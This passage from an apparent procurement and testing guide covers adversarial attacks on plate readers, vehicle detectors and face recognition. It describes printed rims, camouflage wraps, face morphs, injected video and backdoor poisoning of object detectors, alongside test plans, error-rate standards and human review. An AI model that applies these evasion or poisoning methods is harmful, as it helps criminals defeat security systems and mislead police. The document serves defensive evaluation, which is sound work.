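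The disruption rim cut correct reads by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sun. These are relative figures, so if the software read 80 plates in 100 correctly without the rim, a 60% cut would leave 32. The impersonation rim produced the chosen number in 13.8% of pictures overall and 17.8% at dusk. Because that number was so close to the real one, the result doesn't show that a thief could pass a car off as any other.

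Both rims did badly at night with flash. Number plates reflect light back towards its source, so the plate shone while the printed rim stayed dark. The disruption rim even raised correct reads by 35%. The paper suggests this happened because the rim was designed to make the detector draw its box around the whole rim, which helped the software find a plate whose characters were then easy to read. This matters for real installations because many roadside cameras light plates with infrared. The study did not test infrared cameras, but the paper suggests that a different rim material could make the rims work at night.

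SPAR involved one car, one plate and one reader, and it does not claim that its attack would work on others. The researchers chose not to try the attack on commercial products, to avoid enabling real harm. The study does show how much a copy of a model, such as one extracted from a stolen camera, helps an attacker with little money or expertise.

Criminals may also use devices that Texas bans. In the paper's comparison with earlier work, one such device, which lit spots on the plate electronically, achieved impersonation in 91.4% of physical tests. The ban would do little to deter someone already driving a stolen van.

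### Patterns that cover a whole car

In August 2026 the security specialist Bill Swearingen and Donut Media, a motoring channel, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock Safety camera. Swearingen announced the result at the Def Con security conference. TechSpot quoted him as saying, "We proved it was effective." He had run about 31 million trials in the previous year and said his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he had tried. He was raising money to sell clothing printed with the patterns.

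The video that followed was less impressive. According to Carscoops, the camera detected the bare Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said it would not save a picture if confidence was below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

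Carscoops doesn't describe a run with plain film over the windows, so it is hard to tell whether the final result came mainly from the pattern or from hiding the glass. The test shows that a car can escape this camera's detector, but it is weak evidence for the pattern itself. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) suggests that most clothing of this kind is "security theater" and that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. Buyers should be just as sceptical of a supplier's claim that its cameras can't be fooled.

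Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects*, ran a more careful experiment. They wrapped a Peugeot 307 in patterned matte film and took 394 pictures of the car outdoors, with and without the wrap, from many angles, at two distances and from a rooftop. They ran six public detectors on the pictures. The table gives the share in which each detector missed the car.

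| Detector | Without wrap | With wrap | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% | +2.50 |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% | −3.20 |

Two detectors missed the car less often with the wrap on. According to the paper, this is partly because the light and camera positions changed in the week between the two sets of photographs. If such changes can lower a miss rate by three points, the rises for YOLO11 and RT-DETR may not be due to the wrap either. Only the rises for YOLOv5 and perhaps YOLOv8 stand out.

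In simulation, the camouflage had raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.78% to 59.50%, more than twice the increase on the real car. Several things weakened it on the real car. The pattern had been designed for a different car and an older detector, and had to be stretched to fit the Peugeot. The windows and wheels remained visible. In the evening, YOLOv5's miss rate with the wrap fell to 7.6%, probably because the camera could no longer capture the pattern's detail. A pattern made for the right car and detector might work better, so the study doesn't set an upper limit on the danger.

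Detectors made stranger errors in pictures taken from a drone, labelling the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. The roof carries the full pattern, and the wheels, which usually help identify a car, are hidden from above. There were only 26 such pictures, too few to give a reliable error rate, but the results are enough reason for a police force that uses drones to ask for a separate overhead test.

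Scale models are a poor substitute for a real vehicle. In the same study, YOLOv5 missed the plain model in 31.56% of pictures and the camouflaged one in 19.84%, the reverse of the result for the Peugeot. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used printed models 18 centimetres long for its physical test, and describes the usual accuracy measure as unreliable because there were so few pictures.

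### Misreads without an attacker

Dirt and plate holders cause some ordinary misreads by license plate cameras, and the software confuses similar characters, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute is an American legal group whose lawyers represent residents suing cities over these cameras. Flock Safety has claimed accuracy rates ranging from 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

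Police in Roseville, California, examined 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them. Alerts are a tiny and unusual fraction of readings, but Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* presents the result as though the cameras read only 29% of all plates correctly.

A plate reader can read 93% of plates correctly and still be wrong in most of its alerts, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose it scans a million cars, 100 of which are wanted. It produces 93 correct alerts and 70,000 misreads. If one misread in 300 matches a plate on the watchlist, the system also sends 233 false alerts, about 71% of all alerts. The one-in-300 rate is invented for illustration, and the real rate depends on the length of the watchlist and whether partial matches count. A specification should therefore require separate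 figures for accuracy per reading and accuracy per alert.

### A test plan

The test plan should first specify what the attacker knows about the system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that hide road signs on four commercial car models, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect, although the original papers had reported average success of 51.6%. The other two worked every time. A camera tested only with patterns from research papers will therefore probably pass, but may still have a weakness that someone could exploit on every drive. Because the supplier has its own model's weights, it can run a harder test, using a pattern optimised against the exact version it is selling.

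Tests should match the physical conditions of the installation, with real cameras at their actual height, full-size vehicles moving at normal speeds, and the camera's own infrared lighting at night. Results for each condition need to be kept separate, because SPAR's averages hide both its success in sunlight and its failure under flash. The plan should also include evasion unrelated to AI, such as dirt and tinted covers. *YouTuber Invents Device That Hides License Plates From Flock Cameras* (Hughes, 2026) describes a smart-glass cover that obscures the plate only as the car passes a camera. Training can't enable a model to read characters that the camera can't see, but the system can still record that a vehicle passed without a readable plate.

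Each test run with a pattern needs two comparison runs on the same day, one with nothing added and one with a plain rim or wrap of the same size. The run with nothing added measures how often the system misreads anyway. The plain rim or wrap shows whether the pattern matters or any large border would have the same effect. The Yaris test lacked this second comparison.

Testers should then sort every pass by its outcome: a correct number, a wrong number, the attacker's chosen number, or no plate found. They should also record whether the right alert reached the control room. Testing the model alone can overstate or understate how vulnerable the complete system is. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks that succeeded 50% to 90% of the time against a model succeeded 6.6% of the time or less against a complete system that remembers signs it has already seen.

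The number of attempts limits what a tester can conclude. If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Sixty attempts without a success rule out only rates above about 5%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1%.

Since Article 15 sets no pass mark, the buyer has to choose one and settle it with the supplier before testing begins. A first version for a plate reader might say:

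- **Attacker:** an independent tester has full access to the delivered model and knows about its defences.
- **Passes:** 300 each in daylight, at dusk and at night, for the bare plate, the plain rim and each patterned rim.
- **Evasion:** in every condition, correct reads with the disruption rim are no more than 10 percentage points below those with the plain rim.
- **Impersonation:** the system never reports the attacker's chosen number in any set of 300 passes.
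- **Unreadable plates:** the system flags at least 95% of vehicles whose plates it can't read.

With two patterned rims, the test requires 3,600 passes, or 60 hours at one pass a minute. The threshold for impersonation is the strictest because a false match can send armed officers after an innocent driver, whereas a car that evades one camera may be caught by the next. Based on the published figures, fast-alpr would fail on impersonation.

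The same plan can be adapted to other kinds of object recognition. For a customs scanner, testers would vary how an object lies in a bag and what lies on top of it, and would use an ordinary object of similar size and density for comparison.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attack images to the training data, works best against patterns similar to those in the added images. It takes extra computing time, can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and has to be repeated and retested when the supplier replaces the model. Kalidasu and Ganapathy recommend it for attacks that resemble splashes of mud, which are hard to tell from real dirt.

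A supplier can also clean up the image before the model sees it, or limit the unusually strong internal signals that patterns produce. Kalidasu and Ganapathy expect this to stop simple rims like theirs, but didn't test it. An attacker who knows about a defence can often design around it. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues used a pattern that fills the whole scene to attack ObjectSeeker, which they describe as the leading defence for object detectors. In simulation, the pattern reduced the share of people detected by 43 percentage points without ObjectSeeker and by 35 with it.

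Adding a second type of sensor means an attacker has to deceive both types. A printed rim may look dull beside a bright plate in an infrared image, and radar can detect a vehicle that the image software missed. The buyer has to pay for the extra hardware and maintenance, and needs a rule for handling conflicting readings.

Adding cameras can also help, but usually less than it would if they failed independently. If each of three cameras misses a patterned car 60% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. Cameras that run the same model do not fail independently. In the worst case, a pattern that fools one fools all three, and the combined miss rate stays at 60%.

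Weather can have a similar effect when all the cameras share it, even if their models differ. Suppose each camera misses 90% of patterned cars in sunshine and 30% under cloud, and half the days are sunny. Each camera still misses 60% on average, but the share of cars missed by all three is 72.9% on sunny days and 2.7% on cloudy days, or 37.8% overall.

Buying from two suppliers reduces the overlap in failures but does not remove it, and it requires a second licence and more computing. In *VFACamou* (2026), a pattern made to hide people from one detector also worked on seven others, with success rates from 40% to 96%. Older patterns in the same comparison mostly worked much less well on other detectors. Two products may also contain the same open-source model under different brand names, so a buyer should ask what each one is built on. The buyer should then drive the patterned car past all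 the cameras and count how often they all fail.

Most cameras already take several pictures of the same car, so comparing them takes little extra work, but the result depends on the rule for combining them. Wang and colleagues point out that if a system keeps anything it detects even once, an attacker must succeed at every moment to hide a sign but only once to make a false one appear. The table applies this to five pictures of a plate. It assumes that the pictures are independent, and that each one fails to give the true number 60% of the time and gives the attacker's chosen number 13.8% of the time, which is SPAR's overall rate.

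| Rule | True number escapes | Chosen number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Use one picture | 60% | 13.8% |
| Accept any number that appears at least once in five | 8% | 52% |
| Accept a number that appears at least three times in five | 68% | 2% |

Accepting a reading from any one picture makes evasion hard and impersonation easy, and requiring most of the pictures to agree does the reverse. Pictures taken within a second of each other share the same light and angle, so the two rules would differ less in practice. A police force can use both, keeping every reading for later searches but alerting a patrol car only when most of the pictures agree.

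### Checking the plate before a stop

A person who looks at the photograph can catch most impersonations and ordinary misreads, because a rim like SPAR leaves the plate legible to people. Human review cannot catch evasion, which produces no alert to check.

In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, used four cars to box in a Range Rover that the journalist Joel Feder was reviewing. They had been tracking it through Flock Safety cameras for days. Feder (2026) recounts in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that a plate reading 34 03 DTM had gone missing at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The report of the missing plate left out the two small digits in the middle, so the watchlist entry became 34 DTM. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM, as the photograph on an officer's phone clearly showed. An officer told him that police were tracking four other cars with similar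 plates around Minnesota that week.

The camera's failure to register the small digits made little difference. Flock Safety, quoted by Schneier, said the system would have flagged the car even if the digits had been full size. Partial matching is reasonable when a witness remembers only half a plate number, but it becomes dangerous when a partial entry looks like a complete one on an officer's screen. A specification can require the watchlist to mark partial entries and the alert to show the missing characters as gaps beside the photograph.

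Police need to do the check before they stop a vehicle, because mistakes are hard to sort out at the roadside. In Plymouth, a check of the vehicle's identification number found no problem, but the officers still believed the plates were stolen. Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) reports that another journalist driving one of the manufacturer's cars in Nebraska spent 90 minutes at the roadside because a police database could not verify the vehicle's number.

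The Institute for Justice lists a 2024 case in Toledo, Ohio, in which a camera misread a 7 on a licence plate as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Officers drew their guns in nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases the institute had analysed. Those cases came from news reports and court records, which tend to capture the most frightening stops, so the proportion among all mistaken stops is probably lower. The machine caused only about a third of the errors. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted the system's output. An officer who compares the photograph only with a wrong watchlist entry will not notice the mistake, so officers should check the plate number, the issuing state and the vehicle's make and colour against the original crime report.

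Checking every alert would take Roseville little time. Its 1,427 alerts over two years come to about two a day, so even five minutes on each would take ten minutes a day. A large city with hundreds of alerts a day would need dedicated staff, or a rule that officers may not act on an alert until they have checked it themselves. The Roseville Police Department says that an alert is never the sole justification for a stop and that officers must establish independent grounds first. To make such a rule enforceable, the software can require an officer to type in the plate from the photograph before it releases the vehicle's location, and log the entry for auditors.

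## Testing face recognition against impostors

An officer who doubts a plate reading can check it against the photograph character by character, but strangers' faces are much harder to check. At a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde explained that people recognise a friend in widely varying photographs but often fail to match a stranger standing in front of them to a single picture. An impostor who gets past the software may therefore also get past the officer.

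Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. In verification, it compares one person with one claimed identity, as when an airport gate checks a traveller against their passport photograph. In identification, it compares one face with many, as when police search a crowd for people on a watchlist or look for a suspect in an archive of custody photographs.

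Someone travelling on another person's passport needs the system at the border gate to match their face to the passport photo. A wanted man in a crowd needs to avoid matching his photograph on the watchlist, and sunglasses and a scarf may be enough. He can also avoid a match, without a disguise, if he can get that photograph deleted. Searches of photo archives attract both kinds of attacker. A person applying for a second passport under a false name wants the search to miss the first one, while someone who wants to send the police after an innocent person needs a false match.

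A match threshold strict enough for a passport gate can produce too many false matches when the software searches a crowd. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. A thief who tries a stolen passport at a gate is compared with one photo, so his chance of success is 0.01%. If the software compares a passer-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, the chance of a false match with at least one of them is about 10%. Buyers of a crowd search system need error rates measured on a watchlist as long as their own.

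### Masks, morphs and injected video

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera an artefact such as a printed photograph, a tablet or a mask. A silicone mask modelled on someone else can be used to impersonate that person, while a surgical mask can only be used to evade recognition. Wearing printed patterns like those tried on vehicle detectors to confuse a face camera is also a presentation attack.

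A face morph is used earlier, when somebody applies for a passport. Software aligns and blends two faces into one photograph that resembles both people. The person with a clean record submits the photograph and receives a genuine passport, which the other person can also use. Checking the paper, chip or digital signature doesn't reveal the fraud, because the document is real. The method works best with two people of the same sex and similar age and race.

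*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for passport and border agencies, refers to cases in Slovenia and to activists who got a blended photograph, or morph, into a passport in 2018. Nobody knows how common morphs are, because the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

Mei Ngan of NIST showed a 2026 workshop that leading developers' face recognition software had become far better at matching ordinary photographs over seven years but hardly less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. A likely reason is that the software has to accept an honest traveller whose photograph is nine years old, and a good morph may differ no more from each of its two users than that photograph differs from the traveller.

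In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a picture or video, often a deepfake, directly into the system. A phone app that asks for a selfie is an obvious target because the attacker owns the phone and can replace the camera's output with a file. At a staffed border gate, the attacker would first have to get access to the cable, the network or the gate's computer. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics nevertheless expect border systems to become more exposed as they rely more on digital transmission, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. They also warn that a successful injection can be repeated many times, whereas a person wearing a mask has to turn up for each attempt.

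### Two error rates and one threshold

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attackers. If a detector accepts 7 of 100 masks and rejects 10 of 1,000 genuine travellers, its APCER is 7% and its BPCER is 1%.

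Both rates depend on the threshold the operator sets for treating an attempt as an attack. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. In NIST's main test, the best detector for one type of attack missed 13% of attempts when set to reject 1% of genuine users. Cutting the misses to 1% meant rejecting 20% of genuine users, even with the detector best suited to that setting. A buyer can learn little from one rate alone, because a detector that rejects everyone has an APCER of 0%. The standard defines the rates but sets no pass mark, so a specification has to give a limit for both at the same threshold.

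Reports on morphs use the same two error rates under different names. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing evaluation of morph detectors, uses MACER for the share of morphs missed and BSCER for the share of genuine photographs flagged, in line with a newer standard, ISO/IEC 20059.

### How well software detects masks and screens

NIST's main evaluation of presentation attack detection, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. The nine types of attack were all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST has named only the types that several developers' algorithms detected well.

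The table shows the share of attacks missed by the best algorithm for each type when it rejected 1% of genuine users.

| Attack | Missed, looking for impersonation | Missed, looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Printed photo or tablet, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Printed photo or tablet, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
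| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Different algorithms led in different rows, so a buyer that pays for only one will not get all these results. Paying for several may be worthwhile, because when Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four good algorithms, the combination beat the best single one on every type of impersonation attack. The zeros also need caution. NIST had 207 pictures of silicone masks, and by the 3/n rule used for vehicle tests, no misses in 207 independent attempts is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 1.4%.

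Some detectors seem to rely on clues around the face. Errors rose for every algorithm when the picture was cropped to remove the edge of the tablet and the attacker's hands. An acceptance test should therefore include a screen held close enough to fill the frame.

The evasion results are a poor guide to performance in crowds, because the people in the pictures were cooperative, faced the camera and kept a neutral expression. The best algorithms detected every surgical or fabric mask, but many people in a railway station wear one for their health, so detecting a mask doesn't identify an attacker. The evaluation also left out injected video and any defence that uses special hardware, such as infrared or depth sensors, or asks the user to do something. A gate with such sensors could do better than the table suggests, but its supplier should have to prove that separately.

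The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested 18 products for checking identity remotely. Twelve were passive, meaning they only analyse the image, and six were active, meaning the user must respond to a prompt, such as turning their head. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive product, from Paravision, kept accepted attacks within the department's limit. It accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active product from Idemia accepted 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active product accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, which would be 3,000 people a day at an airport with 50,000 daily travellers.

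### Morphs made with unfamiliar tools

Passport offices often have only the photograph an applicant sends in. A single-image detector examines it for traces of blending, such as faint double outlines around the iris or uneven skin texture. A differential detector also needs a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate, and checks whether the two show the same person.

In the best cases, single-image detectors catch 100% of morphs made with tools represented in their training data, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photographs, according to NIST. On morphs made with other software, detection can drop to well below 40%, because each tool leaves its own traces and a detector trained on one set may not recognise another. The best differential detectors catch between 72% and 90% of morphs across a range of tools, because they rely more on the identity of the face than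 on flaws in the image.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made by the university's own method. When photographs were printed and scanned, most of the detectors classified nearly all of them as morphs, including genuine ones, which matters to any passport office that accepts paper photographs by post.

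Detectors have improved a great deal since 2020, but so have the tools for making morphs. Biometric Update reports that Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the 2026 workshop that morphs made with diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators, are the hardest to detect. NIST has added two diffusion-based methods to its tests. A leading differential detector that Ngan gave as an example caught about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. She still listed unfamiliar morphing tools as a problem for single-image detectors.

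An average score can hide a detector's weakness against a particular morphing tool. A detector that catches every morph from five familiar tools and 40% from a sixth averages 90% across the six, but a criminal who knows its weakness will use the sixth. The contract should therefore require the supplier to list the tools in its training data. An independent tester can then choose others, keep them secret until the test, set the threshold in advance and report the result for each tool separately. The genuine photographs in the test should come from the agency's own files, because blurred or badly lit pictures can raise the false alarm rate.

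### Testing for injected video

A product can pass every test under ISO/IEC 30107 and still accept a deepfake from a virtual camera, because that standard covers only attacks made in front of the lens. The European standards body CEN approved a separate technical specification for injected data, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024, initially for three years. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, it covers defences meant to stop an attacker from replacing the camera's data and defences meant to detect fake material that gets in anyway. The specification leaves out cryptographic protections such as secure chips, so a buyer who wants the camera to sign its images, allowing the gate to reject any from elsewhere, has to ask for that separately.

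Under CEN/TS 18099, a laboratory rates each attack by the time, skill, equipment and access it needs. An international version is in preparation, and its first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), sets out three levels of evaluation. At the lowest level, developers may assess their own product. The middle level requires at least 10 kinds of fake material, two ways of injecting them and 25 person-days of work. The highest requires 15 kinds, three ways and at least 30 person-days. An attack counts if it works once and the tester can then repeat it. A few attempts are enough, since a working injection can be sent repeatedly with little variation.

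The draft also requires the laboratory to check how often the system rejects genuine users, and gives 15% as an example of a rate too high to pass. That limit may suit an app whose users can try again at home. At the airport with 50,000 travellers a day, it would allow 7,500 rejections daily, so a border agency should set its own limit.

In 2026, the testing company iBeta began offering evaluations against CEN/TS 18099 at up to the highest level. A sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), gives 2027 as the planned publication date of the ISO/IEC standard. Until then, a specification can cite the CEN document and the level. It should also state whether the laboratory tested the phone app, the border gate or both, because a certificate for one doesn't cover the other.

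### Five morphs among 50,000 travellers

Suppose the gates at a large airport check 50,000 travellers a day, five of whom carry morphed passports. A differential detector catches 70% of morphs and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else, which is close to the performance Ngan described. The five morphs are a guess. On an average day, the detector flags 3.5 morphs and about 500 honest travellers. The share of alarms that are real is

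(5 × 0.70) / (5 × 0.70 + 49,995 × 0.01) = 3.5 / 503.5 ≈ 0.7%

or about one in 144. As with plate alerts, most alarms are false because nearly everyone checked is honest.

If each alarm takes an officer ten minutes to resolve, the day's alarms need 84 hours of work, or 12 officers spending seven hours each. The alarms won't be spread evenly over the day. If a fifth of the day's travellers land within one hour, they will set off about 100 alarms, and clearing these within the hour takes 17 officers. An agency with fewer will have queues, and its officers may start waving people through, especially after a hundred false alarms in a row.

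A higher threshold cuts the workload but misses more morphs. The first row of the table below is the example above. The detection rates in the other two rows are invented to show the effect, and the agency would have to measure its own.

| False alarm rate | Morphs detected | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Officer-hours a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 3.5 | 500 | 84 | 0.7% |
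| 0.3% | 55% | 2.75 | 150 | 25 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 2 | 50 | 9 | 3.8% |

Moving from the bottom row to the top catches 1.5 more morphs a day for 75 more hours of work, or 50 hours per additional morph. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is likely to be using the morphs and what else the officers could be doing. Even the bottom row produces 25 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real at 70% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.007%, or one genuine traveller in 14,000. A test would need about 43,000 genuine travellers with no false alarms to demonstrate that rate.

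Ngan and Grother suggest setting the threshold so that the review team can handle the daily number of false alarms. For automated gates, they mention two other ways of limiting rejections. The agency could make the face matcher slightly less strict to offset the morph detector's rejections. But morphs tend to score lower than genuine photographs, so a looser matcher also accepts more morphs, leaving only the detector to stop them. The agency could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs in person. This is more attractive, provided the country does so for every applicant, including those who apply from abroad.

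Ngan has also suggested running detectors in the background at first, with officers investigating flagged cases afterwards. Nobody would be stopped at the gate because of an alarm, and the agency would learn its real false alarm rate and perhaps get a first idea of how many morphs it sees. But anyone carrying a morph will have left the airport by the time an officer reviews the case.

### Comparing the remedies

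The surest protection against morphs is for passport offices to take the photograph themselves, so that applicants have no chance to blend it with another person's. This is inconvenient for people who live far from an office, but town halls, post offices or approved photographers can take the picture and send it directly to the agency. A photo booth can do the same without staff, but it needs presentation attack detection, because an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph. Ten-year passports issued just before the change will remain valid for a decade, and a border agency cannot control how other countries take their photographs.

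Passport offices that still accept applicants' own photographs can search them against past applications. In an honest renewal, the search returns the applicant's old photographs with very high scores. With a morph, it tends to return the same person with lower scores, or two different people. Many passport offices already own the software, so Ngan and Grother think they could use it before buying a dedicated morph detector.

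Comparing the passport photograph with a live image at the border works regardless of how the passport office took the photograph. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which started in October 2025, strengthens this check for repeat visitors. When people from outside the EU come for short stays, border authorities register them with a live picture of the face and, for most visitors who don't need a visa, four fingerprints. Visa holders have already given their fingerprints when they applied. On later visits, border authorities check the traveller's face or fingerprints against that record. If the check fails, they can search the whole system to find out whether the person is registered under another name.

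The EU's Entry/Exit System makes it harder for two people to share a passport with a morphed photo, which blends both their faces. On the first visit, the passport photo may be the only earlier picture available, and the morph can pass. The system then keeps a live picture of that traveller. If the accomplice later arrives on the same passport, the gate can compare two unblended faces, which is much easier than comparing a face with a morph. However, the system normally deletes a record three years after the traveller's last exit, and it doesn't register EU citizens, so it offers no protection against a morph in an EU passport.

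Second-line inspection, where an officer takes a flagged traveller aside, works only as well as the officer's method. In a study that Robertson presented, untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster, and explaining morphs to them improved results by only 10 percent, Biometric Update reports. Other studies found that people who check faces for a living do no better. If officers at the example airport did as badly as the untrained group, they would catch little more than one of the 3.5 morphs that the detector flags each day. Robertson advises choosing officers who are super-recognisers, people with a natural talent for recognising strangers.

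Better evidence also helps officers detect morphs. Under NIST's guidance, the officer first examines the passport photograph for visible traces of blending, then compares it with the gate picture for missing or different features, such as scars, moles and the shape of the ears. Next, the officer takes a new, high-quality photograph and runs three comparisons: the passport with the gate picture, the passport with the new picture, and the gate picture with the new one. For an honest traveller, the gate and new pictures should match best, and the passport should match the new picture better than the gate picture. If the passport still matches the new picture unusually badly and is only a year or two old, it may contain a morph, but if it is nine years old, the traveller's ageing could explain the poor match. Fingerprints stored in the passport can settle many cases, because they belong to the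 person who applied, and an accomplice can't match them.

Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, a deployer may not act on a match from a high-risk remote identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates, because they perform verification rather than identification. It takes effect with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 at the earliest.

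A second officer's check catches more false matches when the two officers judge separately. Suppose one officer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If a second officer with the same error rate judges independently, both confirm only 4% of them. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, the figure stays close to 20%. Even officers who work separately share some errors, because a false match usually involves two people who look alike. Requiring both officers to confirm a match also means missing more true ones. If each officer confirms 90% of true matches, the pair confirms only 81%.

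The requirement that two people confirm a match does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In a country with such a law, police could act on a match confirmed by one person, while a shop searching for banned customers would need two, if data protection law allowed the search at all. The Act still forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output, so at least one person must review the match. Governments can argue that officers following a suspected bomber through a station have no time to find a second reviewer. That argument reasonably supports an exception in urgent cases, but it is weak for searches of a photo archive, where a few minutes rarely matter. A police force can require a second reviewer for archive searches in its own rules, and have the software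 hide the first officer's answer from the second and record both in the search log.

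## Checking training data, models, watchlists and suppliers

A plate reader or face matcher can pass every acceptance test and still contain a backdoor, because a test reveals the backdoor only if the test images include its trigger. Buyers also need to find out who supplied and labelled the training images, which older model the supplier started from, and who can change the watchlist.

### Where a model comes from

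In late 2025 Flock Safety accidentally exposed an online panel that tracked the work of its annotators, the people who label images to train a model. According to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, the company used workers from the freelance site Upwork, some of them in the Philippines. Wilkins (2025), in *AI Surveillance Startup Caught Using Sweatshop Workers to Monitor US Residents*, adds that they transcribed number plates, sorted vehicles by colour, make and model, and labelled recordings of car crashes. Screenshots in their instructions showed plates from five American states, though it isn't clear where all the footage came from.

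Neither article reports any tampering, but a city could have vetted every Flock employee who worked on its cameras and still not known that freelancers abroad were training the model to distinguish characters such as B and 8.

Suppliers usually download a pre-trained vision model that already recognises common shapes instead of training one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images, such as number plates. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes both this and paying another company to do the training as common practice for object detectors.

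| Stage | Who could tamper | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Images collected from the web | Anyone who controls one of the websites | The file differs from the one originally listed |
| Images from police cameras | Staff of the force or the hosting company | Pictures with no record of camera, time or place |
| Labels | An annotator, or the firm that hires them | A second annotator disagrees |
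| Pre-trained model | Its developer, or someone who swaps the download | A wrong signature exposes a swap, but not a dishonest developer |
| Fine-tuning | The supplier's engineers or a training contractor | Repeating the training produces a model that behaves differently |
| Update | Anyone who can use the supplier's release account | A missing signature, or new errors on the buyer's own test images |

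*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The paper covers the most advanced general-purpose models, but the distinction is useful for cameras too. A sabotaged plate reader will probably do badly in an ordinary accuracy test, while one subverted through a backdoor may do as well as before.

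### How a backdoor gets into a model

A person detector learns from photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. An attacker who wants it to overlook anyone in a certain blue T-shirt can add photographs of people wearing the shirt and leave out their boxes. During training, software adjusts the model wherever its boxes differ from those in the training data. The model learns from the ordinary photographs to find people, and from the poisoned ones that marking someone in the blue shirt is a mistake. It can fit both sets of photographs by treating the shirt as a sign that nobody is there.

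Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, tested backdoors that make a detector miss anyone wearing a particular shirt. They bought the shirts online for about $3.50 each and filmed 19 test videos, including one in a crowded underground cafeteria. When the attacker supplied poisoned data or carried out the training, the detector missed the wearer all or nearly all of the time in most of the videos. When the attacker supplied a pre-trained model that the victim then adapted, it missed the wearer 78% of the time on average. Distance and lighting made the most difference, because the camera has to capture the shirt clearly. On ordinary images, the backdoored detectors were as accurate as clean ones.

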